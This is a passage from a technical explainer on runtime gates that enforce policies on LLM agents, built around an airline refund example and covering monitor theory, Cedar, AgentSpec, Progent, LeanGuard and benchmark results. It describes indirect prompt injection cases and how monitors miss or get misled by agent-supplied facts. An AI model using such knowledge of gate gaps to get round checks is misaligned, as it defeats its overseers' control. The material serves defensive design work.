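A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. If the airline required a confirmation email within ten minutes of a refund, any violation would occur at a definite moment, when the ten minutes ran out. But a monitor couldn't prevent the violation by halting the program, because time would keep passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, halting the program does prevent a violation.

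Several of Schneider's monitors can also run together and enforce all of their rules at once, so the airline can write and maintain a separate gate for each rule.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), gave the monitor more power. Their edit automaton can suppress an action that the program attempts, and it can insert actions of its own. Together, these let it hold actions back and release them later. It could enforce the confirmation rule like this:

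1. The program attempts a refund. The monitor holds it back, and the program carries on as if the refund had gone through.
2. The monitor also holds back whatever the program attempts next, to keep the actions in order.
3. The program attempts the confirmation email. The held sequence now complies, so the monitor releases all of it.

If the program never tries to send the email, the refund never goes out. Databases handle transactions similarly, making a group of changes visible only when the group is complete.

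Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for renewal properties, provided that doing nothing complies and that a program can tell whether a finite trace complies. A renewal property is one where an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. Every safety property is a renewal property. The confirmation rule is also one if a single email can cover all the refunds before it, because the trace then complies again after each email.

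The method fails if every refund needs its own email and the refunds overlap. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same difficulty with resources that a program opens and must later close. In the sequence open 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3 and so on, the program eventually closes every resource, but after the first step at least one is always open. A busy airline would always have some refund awaiting its email, so a monitor that had to preserve the order of actions could never release them.

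### When the application cannot hold an action back

An edit automaton can hold back an action only if nothing else depends on it having happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Agents face this problem constantly because most tool calls return something the agent needs. If the assistant looks up a booking between the refund and the confirmation, the monitor can't hold back the lookup, because the assistant needs the booking details to continue.

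*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Srikar Reddy, 2009) shows that monitors that must return a result for every action can still enforce more than safety properties, including some liveness properties. So the airline's refund tool could queue the payment and return "refund pending", which would be true, unlike "refund paid". The application could then release the payment when the assistant sends the email. This isn't possible if the tool pays at once.

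In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules a gate can still enforce when it cannot delay actions. In his model, the gate bases its decision on the proposed action, the actions already executed and the values of some predicates, and any action the application executes is permanent.

Ray asks that a gate be both sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the executed trace obeys the policy whatever the agent proposes, so there are no misses. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters anything when the agent's proposals comply, so there are no false blocks. A gate can trivially achieve soundness alone by blocking everything, or transparency alone by allowing everything.

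### Ray's theorem in both directions

A prefix is good if it still has some compliant continuation. Take a policy that at least one trace satisfies, and fix the predicates that the gate may read. Ray states that a deterministic gate written in a given rule language can enforce this policy soundly and transparently if and only if

- the policy is a safety property, and
- the language can recognise the policy's good prefixes.

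The second condition depends on the language. One that can't keep a running total for each customer, for instance, can't express the refund cap.

Suppose first that both conditions hold. The programmer then has a recogniser, a small program that reads a trace one action at a time and enters a "bad" state as soon as the prefix is bad. The gate runs the recogniser alongside the agent. For each proposed action, it calculates the state the recogniser would enter next. If that state is bad, the gate blocks the action and leaves the recogniser where it was. Otherwise, it allows the action and moves the recogniser forward. The executed trace therefore never has a bad prefix. For a safety property, this means the trace complies, so the gate is sound. The gate is also transparent, because compliant proposals never lead to a bad state.

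For the other direction, suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then some violating trace x has no bad prefix, so every prefix of x also begins some compliant trace. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of x in order. At each step, the gate has the same information as it would if the agent were following a compliant trace that begins with the same actions. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action in the compliant trace, and a deterministic gate gives the same verdict for the same information, so it also allows the action in x. The gate therefore allows all of x, which violates the policy and contradicts soundness. So the policy must be a safety property.

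The language must also be able to recognise the good prefixes, because the gate can already do so. The gate can check any finite sequence of actions in order and reject it at the first action it doesn't allow, and the sequences that pass are exactly the good prefixes.

Ray's written proof ends by appealing to a bad prefix of x, which is a mistake because x was chosen for having none. The mistake comes from his formal definition of soundness, which forbids only bad prefixes and so would count a gate that allows everything as sound for the confirmation rule. The argument is easy to repair by requiring the whole executed trace to comply, as the definition above and that of Ligatti and colleagues do. The paper is a single-author preprint still under review, so its other proofs are worth checking just as carefully.

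A gate can't enforce any more policies by replacing forbidden actions than by refusing them, and random choice doesn't add any either. Replacing actions can still make a gate more useful, for example when it replaces a forbidden cancellation with a transfer to a human colleague.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says current runtime monitors give only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. The theorem shows that checking one step at a time can be enough for a run of any length, if the recogniser's state keeps what matters from earlier steps. But such a gate does not look ahead to the rest of the task, so it may allow a harmless action that leaves the agent with no permitted way to finish. The survey calls this the gap between action-level and task-level safety, and reports that no current system bridges it reliably at scale.

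### "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation"

Ray uses this rule to show what an edit automaton can do that a gate can't. The agent's first proposal is a payment, and the gate has to allow or block it immediately.

If the gate blocks the payment, it fails on an agent that would have proposed the confirmation next. All of that agent's proposals complied with the rule, so the gate is not transparent. If the gate allows the payment, it fails on an agent that then looks up bookings forever and never confirms. The money is gone and the rule is broken, so the gate is not sound. Better programming can't help, because the two agents behave identically until the gate has to decide. An edit automaton avoids this problem by holding the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation.

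The airline can get most of what it wants by changing the rule to "Pay no refund without an earlier notice to the customer." This is a safety property, though customers would occasionally be notified of a payment that then fails. The airline could instead adapt Schneider's example of a seller who, after taking payment, may do nothing except deliver the service. Once a refund had gone out, the airline's gate would refuse every action except sending the confirmation email. This would block some compliant behaviour, such as looking up the customer's address before writing, and the assistant could still stop without sending the email.

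The simplest solution is probably to have the refund tool send the email after each payment, so the agent doesn't decide whether to send it. The tool's code can try again if the mail server is down.

### The refund cap as a counter

The refund cap is a safety property, because money paid over the limit stays over the limit. To enforce it, the gate stores a total s for each customer and day, starting at 0. When the agent proposes a refund of v dollars, the gate applies the test

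s + v ≤ 500.

If the test succeeds, the gate allows the refund and replaces s with s + v. Otherwise it refuses and leaves s alone. Here are four proposals for one customer on one day:

| Proposed refund | Total if allowed | Verdict | Stored total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | Allow | $200 |
| $250 | $450 | Allow | $450 |
| $100 | $550 | Refuse | $450 |
| $50 | $500 | Allow | $500 |

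The last refund passes because the refused $100 added nothing to the total. If the gate had counted attempts, the stored total would have reached $550, and the gate would have blocked a permitted refund.

The gate keeps a separate total for each customer and date, starting at 0, so it never resets a total. The date has to come from a clock that the agent can't influence, since an agent that supplied its own date could get a new allowance at any time. Amounts have to be zero or more, because a "refund" of −$200 would reduce the stored total and make room for another $200.

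Ray's model handles one proposal at a time, but an airline's assistant holds many conversations at once. Two conversations with the same customer could each get approval for a $250 refund based on the same $200 total, which would bring the day's refunds to $700. The application therefore has to test and update the total in one indivisible step, which databases can do.

### Whether a rule can ever fire

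Suppose a programmer miswrites the refund cap so that it refuses a refund only if the new total is both above $500 and below $50. No total can be both, so the rule never refuses anything. Tests with permitted refunds all pass, and the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody overpays. A linter, a tool that checks code for mistakes before it runs, should warn about this. To do so, it must work out whether any sequence of actions could make the rule refuse.

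Ray proves that a linter can always answer this question if three conditions hold: counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and each customer's counters are independent of every other customer's. Since a total above $500 can never come back down, the linter can treat all such totals as one value. In whole dollars, that leaves 502 cases, the numbers from 0 to 500 and "more than 500". Since customers don't affect one another, a rule that can fire at all can fire for a single customer, so the linter needs to examine only one. This makes the number of possible situations finite, so the linter can search them all. The memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, although the search may take a long time.

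The answer changes if a language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two of these counters are enough to run any computer program. The program is written as instructions such as "add 1 to the first counter and go to line 5" or "if the second counter is 0, go to line 7; otherwise subtract 1 and go to line 3". One counter can store several numbers at once, for example a, b and c as 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ, while the other is scratch space for multiplying and dividing.

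Ray turns any program of this kind into a rule. Each action by the agent carries out one instruction, and the rule fires if the program reaches its halt instruction. If a linter could always determine whether such a rule ever fires, it could also determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs, so no such linter can exist.

A gate can still enforce the rule, because at each action it only has to carry out one instruction and check whether it has reached the end. But a designer who allows such counters in a rule language can no longer promise a complete check of the rules before deployment. A linter could still find many mistakes, but for some rules it would have to report the result as unknown.

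A developer can easily write a rule that the linter can't fully check without meaning to. "Never refund a customer more in total than they have paid us" resembles the refund cap, but it compares two counters. Each counter only goes up, yet the difference between them can rise and fall. Ray warns that rules with such comparisons can be as powerful as rules whose counters go down. His restricted counters seem to be the sensible default, since they already cover spending caps, rate limits, verification before access and a ban on sending after the user withdraws permission. The language could let developers go beyond them for particular rules, with a notice that the linter can't fully check those rules.

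A rule that can fire may still misstate the policy. If the programmer types $5,000 where the policy has $500, the linter will correctly report that the rule can fire.

### What a gate can guarantee for the airline

A gate can be both sound and transparent for the form rule, the identity rule and the refund cap. For the form rule, the gate needs no memory because it can test each refund request separately. For the identity rule, the gate stores which customer the application has verified and allows a change only if the booking belongs to that customer. This also stops a verified customer from cancelling someone else's booking, which recording only that somebody has logged in would not do. The gate can guarantee the cap only if every refund goes through it, including those that employees pay by hand.

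The eligibility rule is nearly as secure. A forbidden cancellation is a bad prefix, and the booking record is enough to check most of the conditions. The insurance reason is harder to check because somebody has to judge it first. The customer might also board the flight in the short interval between reading the record and cancelling the booking. The application can prevent this by locking the record until the cancellation is complete.

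For the private-data rule, a gate can guarantee only part of what the airline wants. It can reliably check the recipient against a list of approved addresses, but deciding whether a message contains private data often takes judgement, and a message can reveal private facts without quoting them. For example, telling a fellow traveller that the customer "will need a visa" reveals something about the customer's nationality. Schneider showed that a strict ban on such leaks isn't a property of individual traces. A single trace can't show whether the message depended on the passport, because it doesn't contain what the assistant would have written if the passport had been different. A monitor can only enforce something stricter, such as allowing no email to unapproved addresses after the assistant has read passport data, which would also block many harmless emails.

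### The assumption that every predicate is correct

Ray's theorem takes the predicates as given and assumes that each one returns the right answer. If the booking system wrongly lists K7R2 as business class, the gate will allow the cancellation, and the theorem will still be true. For predicates that only a fallible judge can evaluate, Ray replaces the guarantee with a trade-off between misses and false blocks.

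Programmers can also get a predicate wrong by defining it too narrowly. Schneider notes that his rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, and some of these may be deep in the system. If the airline gives its assistant a tool for calendar invitations and the private-data gate checks only emails, the assistant can send anybody an invitation containing a passport number.

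## Rules about a single action

A gate can apply the eligibility rule using only the proposed call, the caller's identity and the current state of the booking, without a record of the agent's earlier actions. The same is true of rules about who may issue refunds or which folders an agent may write to. A programmer can write such rules in an ordinary programming language, a language made for agents or a language made for access control. All three can produce the same decision when a booking's record is complete, but they behave differently when data is missing or somebody adds another rule.

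### The eligibility rule in three forms

In the programming language Python, the rule is one short function:

```python
def may_cancel(booking, now):
    if booking.any_part_flown:
        return False
    return (now - booking.booked_at <= timedelta(hours=24)
            or booking.cancelled_by_airline
            or booking.cabin == "business"
            or booking.reason_covered)
```

The application looks up the booking, so the model supplies only the booking number. The field `reason_covered` holds the separate judgement about whether the insurance covers the reason.

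The second form uses AgentSpec, a rule language for agents that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced. Each rule has a trigger (an event, such as a call to a certain tool), some predicates to check, and an enforcement. The rule fires if all its predicates are true, so the predicates describe the violation and not the permitted case. AgentSpec has a "not", written `!`, but no "or", so the airline needs two rules:

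```
rule @no_cancel_after_flying
trigger
    cancel_booking
check
    any_part_flown
enforce
    stop
end

rule @no_cancel_without_ground
trigger
    cancel_booking
check
    !booked_within_24h
    !cancelled_by_airline
    !is_business
    !reason_covered
enforce
    stop
end
```

The programmer still has to write each predicate as a Python function. The `stop` enforcement ends the run. AgentSpec can also ask the user to approve the action, which would be a poor choice here because the user is the customer.

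Cedar, the third form, is an open-source access-control language from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids. Its first part states who may do what to which resource, and its second part adds conditions:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"cancel_booking",
  resource
)
when {
  !context.booking.anyPartFlown &&
  ( context.now <= context.booking.bookedAt.offset(duration("24h")) ||
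    context.booking.cancelledByAirline ||
    context.booking.cabin == "business" ||
    context.booking.reasonCovered )
};
```

Here `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or". Cedar can't query a database, so the application fills in `context.booking` before it requests a decision. K7R2 meets none of the grounds, so the policy doesn't match and Cedar denies the cancellation.

For an airline with five rules, the Python function is probably the best choice because it is the shortest and every programmer can read it. The argument for Cedar in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* applies more to companies with hundreds of rules written by many people. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between decisions, so an analysis program can translate policies into logical formulas and prove statements about every possible request, which is much harder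 with Python. AgentSpec falls in between, because its rules are easy to read but most of their content is in the Python predicates.

### Defaults, missing fields and conflicts

Cedar denies a request if no policy matches it, but AgentSpec lets an action proceed unless a rule fires. Suppose the airline gives its assistant a new tool for seat upgrades and forgets to write a rule for it. The airline is more likely to hear about the mistake if it uses Cedar, because customers will complain that they can't get upgrades, whereas AgentSpec may let them upgrade for free.

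AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a matching `forbid` always denies the request, and that otherwise a single matching `permit` is enough to allow it. The order of the policies makes no difference. Because one `permit` is enough, if a colleague adds a policy that permits all cancellations, perhaps for a test, the eligibility policy above no longer restricts anything. The airline can prevent this by writing the rule as a prohibition, "forbid cancellation unless the booking is eligible", and adding a general permission to cancel.

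The prohibition can fail because Cedar skips a policy if evaluating it causes an error, for example when a field is missing. If the booking record lacks `anyPartFlown`, Cedar skips the `permit` version and refuses the cancellation, but if it skips the `forbid` version, the general permission still applies and the cancellation goes through. The programmer should therefore begin the `unless` condition with `context.booking has anyPartFlown`, which tests that the field exists, so that Cedar refuses the cancellation when it is missing.

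Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that many companies use to control access to their servers, makes a similar mistake easy. In its language, Rego, a condition negated with `not` is true if the field it checks is missing, so "not flown" would be true of a booking with no flight data. Policy writers also have to set the default to deny themselves and decide how permissions and prohibitions combine.

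A missing identity is easier to handle safely. The software company Classmethod tried Cedar in Strands Agents, an open-source framework for building agents. It reported in *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* that the program refuses every tool if it can't identify the caller.

Two rules can each look sensible and still conflict. In an example from AWS, one policy permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The prohibition overrides the permission, so the permission never has any effect. Cedar's analysis program finds such conflicts. It can also determine whether a change makes the rules stricter or looser, which people often get wrong. In another AWS example, a policy permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and a programmer changes the exception to cover only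 limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new policy looks stricter because it has an extra condition, but it permits a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused.

### When a broad permission defeats a narrow restriction

Rules for one agent often come from several people. The company that runs the application (the host) sets limits for everyone, users add their own, and a particular task may need something tighter. Suppose a customer asks the airline to refund a $120 baggage fee, and two rules apply:

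- A, from the airline: allow a refund if the amount is at most $500.
- B, for this task: deny a refund if the amount is above $120.

The agent confuses the fee with the fare and proposes $450. The verdict depends on how the program combines the rules:

| How the program combines the rules | Verdict on $450 |
|---|---|
| The first matching rule decides, with A first | Allow |
| The first matching rule decides, with B first | Refuse |
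| Any denial overrides every permission | Refuse, in either order |

When A comes first, the program never reaches B. The programmer may not notice, because a test with a $120 refund passes under all three methods.

Agentao, a program for running agents on a user's own computer, tries to avoid this problem through the order of its layers. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, give the order as follows:

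1. Refuse anything that breaks a fixed safety limit.
2. In read-only mode, refuse any tool that could change something.
3. Refuse anything on the list of denials for this run.
4. Apply the first matching rule from the host.
5. Apply the first matching rule from the current mode, such as a planning mode that forbids writing files.
6. Otherwise, ask for confirmation if the tool's own settings require it, and allow the call if they don't.

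If the airline entered B as a denial at step 3, Agentao would refuse the $450 refund. Jin and colleagues chose this order so that broad permissions could not override restrictions on a task. But planning mode's ban on writing files comes at step 5, so a host rule at step 4 that allows writing would override it. Step 6 also allows any installed tool that no rule mentions and whose settings don't require confirmation. The paper has three case studies and no measurements, so it doesn't show how often these gaps would matter in practice.

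### Permissions for one task at a time

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes narrow permissions further by giving every task its own list of allowed calls. The system is a defence against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool when their arguments meet certain conditions. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers.

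Nobody could write such a list by hand for every request, so a language model writes it from the user's request and revises it during the run. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes to allow reading emails, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack.
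3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model narrows the policy to messages to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The policy doesn't allow sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

The planted instruction could also fool the model that revises the policy. Progent therefore compares each revision with the current policy, using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

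A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing new. Any other revision, such as the one at step 2, needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. In one set of tests, only 6% of revisions did.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. The attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second test set, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, served as the agent and wrote the policies.

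These results show that a language model can usually write a narrow policy even when an attacker is trying to mislead it. They don't measure the benefit of the solver, because the program was set to approve every expansion, as a careless user might. The first policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, though the reviewer followed strict assumptions, such as never allowing payments to unrestricted recipients.

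*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) assesses what seems to be an earlier version of Progent. It warns that planted text could lead the system to relax its own rules. The solver now prevents this unless somebody approves the change. The paper's other criticisms still apply: the guarantee is only as good as the policies, and Progent does nothing about attacks on the agent's text replies.

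The problem of order returns when a company adds fixed rules for all tasks. If a fixed rule allows or forbids a call, Progent doesn't consult the task's policy. If rule A were a fixed rule, the $450 refund would go through whatever the task's policy contained. Shi and colleagues claim that the combined policies never allow anything that the fixed policy doesn't, but their algorithm keeps everything the fixed policy allows and lets the task's policy add calls that the fixed policy doesn't mention. The only restrictions certain to hold are the fixed prohibitions. This made little difference in the AgentDojo tests, where the fixed rules allowed only tools that read non-sensitive data, but the airline should not make rule A a fixed rule.

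Progent also assumes that the user is honest. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but the airline's users are its customers, and some of them will ask for things they aren't entitled to. A policy written from the request "cancel K7R2" would allow the cancellation, so the airline would still need the eligibility rule.

### AgentSpec's tests with code, robots and cars

Wang and colleagues compared the same kind of agent with and without AgentSpec in each of three settings. They did not compare AgentSpec with any other guard.

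The first setting was RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 instructions that ask an agent to write or run risky code, with 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the descriptions of the risks. The agent refused many of the instructions on its own and tried to run code in 422 cases, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. Wang and colleagues claim over 90%, which is correct if one leaves out two kinds of risk where the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. The rules then flagged 333 of 364 cases, or 91%. Of the 31 they missed, 22 were code that leaks information through side channels such as timing.

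Wang and colleagues read the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 harmless, and let them run. So about one flag in six was a false alarm, even though every instruction in the set was meant to be risky. For example, all 24 programs flagged for "unsafe deserialization", a risky way of loading stored data, only loaded data they had defined themselves. The test had no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

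The second setting, SafeAgentBench, does include harmless tasks. It also gives household robots dangerous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 handwritten rules, it carried out none. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring onto anything outside a list of things that may get wet, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

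For driving, Wang and colleagues took rules from FixDrive, an earlier project on repairing the behaviour of self-driving cars, and translated them into AgentSpec. They tested the rules on Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in eight scenarios where the car had broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey. With the rules, the car passed all eight every time. Because FixDrive was built around these scenarios, the result mainly shows that AgentSpec can express its rules.

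The checks took very little time. Reading in a rule took about 1.4 milliseconds, and evaluating the predicates took 2.8 milliseconds for code and 1.1 for the robot. The average run lasted 25.4 seconds for code and 9.8 for the robot. These figures leave out the wait for a person's approval or for a model to reconsider its action.

### Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Companies can already buy a gate of this kind. The policy feature of Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents, became generally available in thirteen AWS regions in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against Cedar policies before the tool runs. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that these checks happen outside the agent's code, so they work the same way however the developer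 built the agent. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway also leaves out any that the current policies would always deny.

The first example in AWS's guide to Cedar policies allows one user, John, to process refunds. The stated limit is "$500 or less", but the policy tests `context.input.amount < 500`, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500. Cedar's analysis can't catch this mismatch between the policy and the requirement.

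A more serious problem is that the model supplies some of the facts the rules check. AgentCore's policies read the caller's identity from a login token, which the model can't change, but they read the details of the request from the tool call, which the model writes. The AWS article explains this difference, yet it includes a policy that refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from the tool call. If the model fills in the date from what the customer told it, a customer can get a late refund by lying about when they ordered.

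The airline would make the same mistake if it added the booking date to the arguments of `cancel_booking`. The customer could say "I made it this morning", the model could enter today's date, and the gate would approve the cancellation of K7R2. The tool should accept only the booking number, and trusted code should look up the date. In AgentCore, the simplest place for that code may be the cancellation tool. Agentao's example policy for a customer-support agent has the same flaw. It allows the agent to send a reply if the "confidence" in the tool call is at least 0.9, but the model writes that number itself.

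Amazon says that AgentCore checks each action in milliseconds. Its documentation explains how the feature works but gives no customer data on how often it misses violations or blocks allowed actions. Delta Air Lines plans to use AWS Greenlight, a newer service, to verify that its agents follow airline policy, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Greenlight drafts policies and can install them in AgentCore's gateway.

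### Meaning and history

These languages work well when a rule depends on amounts, dates, names and lists, and when trusted code supplies the values. They work less well when a predicate depends on meaning. Wang and colleagues mention a predicate called `contains_sensitive_info`, for emails that reveal things such as passwords, but somebody has to write the function behind it. A function that searches for the word "password" or for long strings of digits would miss "the usual one, my dog's name and the year I was born". Checking computer code is also difficult, even though code is far more regular than email. One of Wang and colleagues' rules looks for programs that fetch a page from an untrusted website and print it. The rule examines the program's text without tracing how data moves through it, and they accept that tracing the data would be more accurate.

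The other weakness of single-action rules is that they ignore earlier actions. The assistant is allowed to look up a passport number to answer a question about visas, and to email a hotel that the airline has approved for booking enquiries. Each call is fine by itself, but an email sent after the lookup could contain the passport number. A standard Cedar policy can't take the lookup into account because, as AWS's *Temporal policies* points out, it considers only the current request.

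The application can get around this by storing part of the history as current state, such as the running total for the refund cap, and passing it to the policy. Classmethod did this with the number of calls an agent had made. The policy remains a simple comparison, but the rule now also depends on the code that keeps the total. If that code fails to add a refund to the total, the policy will allow the next refund too, and no analysis of the policy will find the mistake.

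## Rules about the order of actions and the flow of data

Somebody writes to the airline, "Please cancel booking M3T9," and the assistant makes three calls:

1. `look_up_booking("M3T9")` returns an unused business-class ticket that belongs to customer C-2044.
2. `cancel_booking("M3T9")` cancels the ticket.
3. `verify_identity("C-2044")` sends a code to the customer's phone, and the person in the chat types it in correctly.

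The airline permits each of these calls on its own. Business-class tickets are eligible, so the eligibility gate allows the cancellation, and the assistant may verify a customer at any time. But the identity rule requires verification before any change, and here the assistant verified the customer after cancelling. If the person had been a stranger, the assistant would have cancelled somebody else's flight before finding out. The same three calls comply if the assistant verifies first, so a check with no memory of earlier calls can't tell the two traces apart.

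### The identity rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about order. De Giacomo and Vardi introduced a version for finite traces in 2013, which suits agents because their conversations end. A formula starts from predicates that are true or false at each step. For customer C-2044, let v be true at a step that successfully verifies this customer, and let c be true at a step that changes one of this customer's bookings. Four operators connect the steps:

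- X φ ("next"): there is a next step, and φ is true there.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

With ¬ for "not", the obvious way to write the identity rule is ¬c U v, "no change until verification". This is too strict, because "until" demands that the verification eventually happens. A customer who asks about baggage and leaves without logging in would break the rule. The airline has to add the case in which nobody changes anything (∨ means "or"):

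(¬c U v) ∨ G ¬c

An example in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the strict form, which forbids refunds before an approval and also requires an approval to occur. A session with no refund and no approval would therefore end as a violation, which an airline would not want.

Operators that refer to the past avoid this problem. With O for "once in the past" and → for "if … then", the rule becomes G (c → O v), which means that whenever a booking changes, a verification has already happened.

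### From the formula to an automaton

To check the rule during a run, a program works out after each step what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Call the formula φ:

- If the step is neither a verification nor a change, the rest must still satisfy φ.
- If the step is a verification, the rest can be anything, so the remaining formula is "true".
- If the step is a change and φ is still the remaining formula, nothing that follows can help, so the remaining formula becomes "false".

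"True" and "false" are final, so only three situations are possible. They are the states of a small automaton, here called Unverified, Verified and Violated. A trace complies if it ends in Unverified or Verified.

| Step | Bad trace | State afterwards | Good trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up M3T9 | Unverified | Look up M3T9 | Unverified |
| 2 | Cancel M3T9 | Violated | Verify C-2044 | Verified |
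| 3 | Verify C-2044 | Violated | Cancel M3T9 | Verified |

Used as a gate, the automaton would block the cancellation in the bad trace and stay in Unverified, so the assistant could verify the customer and try again. The automaton must move to Verified only when the verification tool reports success. If it moves as soon as the assistant proposes a verification, it will reach Verified even when the code is wrong.

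The airline needs one copy of this automaton for each customer, so that verifying one customer doesn't unlock another's bookings. First-order temporal logic builds this into the rule by allowing variables, here b for a booking and k for a customer:

G ∀b ∀k (change(b) ∧ owner(b, k) → O verified(k))

### Temporal contracts

ContrAgent, the system from Xiao and colleagues, pairs each rule for the agent with an assumption about its environment to form a contract. For example, a contract may require the agent to pay refunds only within the authorised limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. If the service sends bad data, the monitor reports a failure of the environment rather than of the agent.

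The same checker can gate live calls and check recorded traces. Because a recorded trace has an end, the checker can give a definite verdict on rules that no gate can enforce, such as G (refund → F email), "an email eventually follows every refund". The obligation to send the email is pending during the run and becomes a violation if the session ends without one. ContrAgent reminds the agent of pending obligations before the session closes, which adds little overhead and probably helps, but the agent can ignore the reminder.

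Xiao and colleagues tested the gate on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures, using 40 tasks in each of seven domains and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
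| Temporal contracts | 90% | 98% |

This test is about as favourable as it could be, because the benchmark supplies each procedure as a graph of constraints, and Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from that graph. An airline would have to start from a policy written in prose. When Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts from the prose policies of *τ²-Bench*, they kept 37 rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out every rule that needs a fact from the database, and doing the same here would exclude most of the eligibility rule.

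### LeanGuard and rules about the past

LeanGuard (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) does read the database. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A policy can check whether something held at the previous event, happened at least once, or has held ever since some earlier event. The airline could use "since" to require that the customer has verified and has not logged out afterward. Each of these operators can also have a time limit or cover only events that concern the same customer or booking.

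LeanGuard allows a call if and only if

some permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no prohibition holds ∧ no error occurs.

The last condition matters when data is missing. LeanGuard then refuses the call, whereas Cedar, as the previous section showed, skips a prohibition it can't evaluate.

Two features of LeanGuard would be useful to any company that pays refunds. It accepts a customer's confirmation only once, and only for the exact action, arguments and database state that the customer saw. It also opens a record before it runs a call. If the bank's server stops responding halfway through a refund, the record stays open and the agent can't pay a second time.

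Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models (from the Chinese company Alibaba) on 278 tasks from *τ²-Bench*. Without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. With LeanGuard, they executed none, which is guaranteed because the same policy blocks and counts the calls. The share of tasks completed is more informative. It fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also explained the refusals. The second drop could be due to chance, although completion of retail tasks still fell by 7.9 percentage points. The overall drop with explanations (1.8 points) is about as large as the share of episodes with a recorded violation (2.0%), but a wrongful cancellation may cost an airline much more than an unfinished task.

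On DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents in that test had no permission to change anything, and their success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. On those, the success rate for ordinary tasks stayed at 75%, while the rate for direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

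### Regular expressions that carry data

A temporal formula usually forbids some orders of actions and allows the rest. A policy in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the sequences of calls allowed for one task, and the program blocks all others. Policies use regular expressions, a notation programmers know from searching text. In Sapien, a dot means "then", a plus sign means "or", an asterisk means "any number of times", and `||` lets two subtasks interleave.

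The addition is memory for data. `@p` stores a call's arguments and result under the name p, and a later predicate can refer to them. Here is a policy for the customer who wants a $120 baggage fee back:

```
look_up_payments(customer="C-1907")@p
  . pay_refund(customer="C-1907", amount=PREDICATE(is_bag_fee))

def is_bag_fee(amount):
    return any(x.kind == "baggage fee" and x.amount == amount
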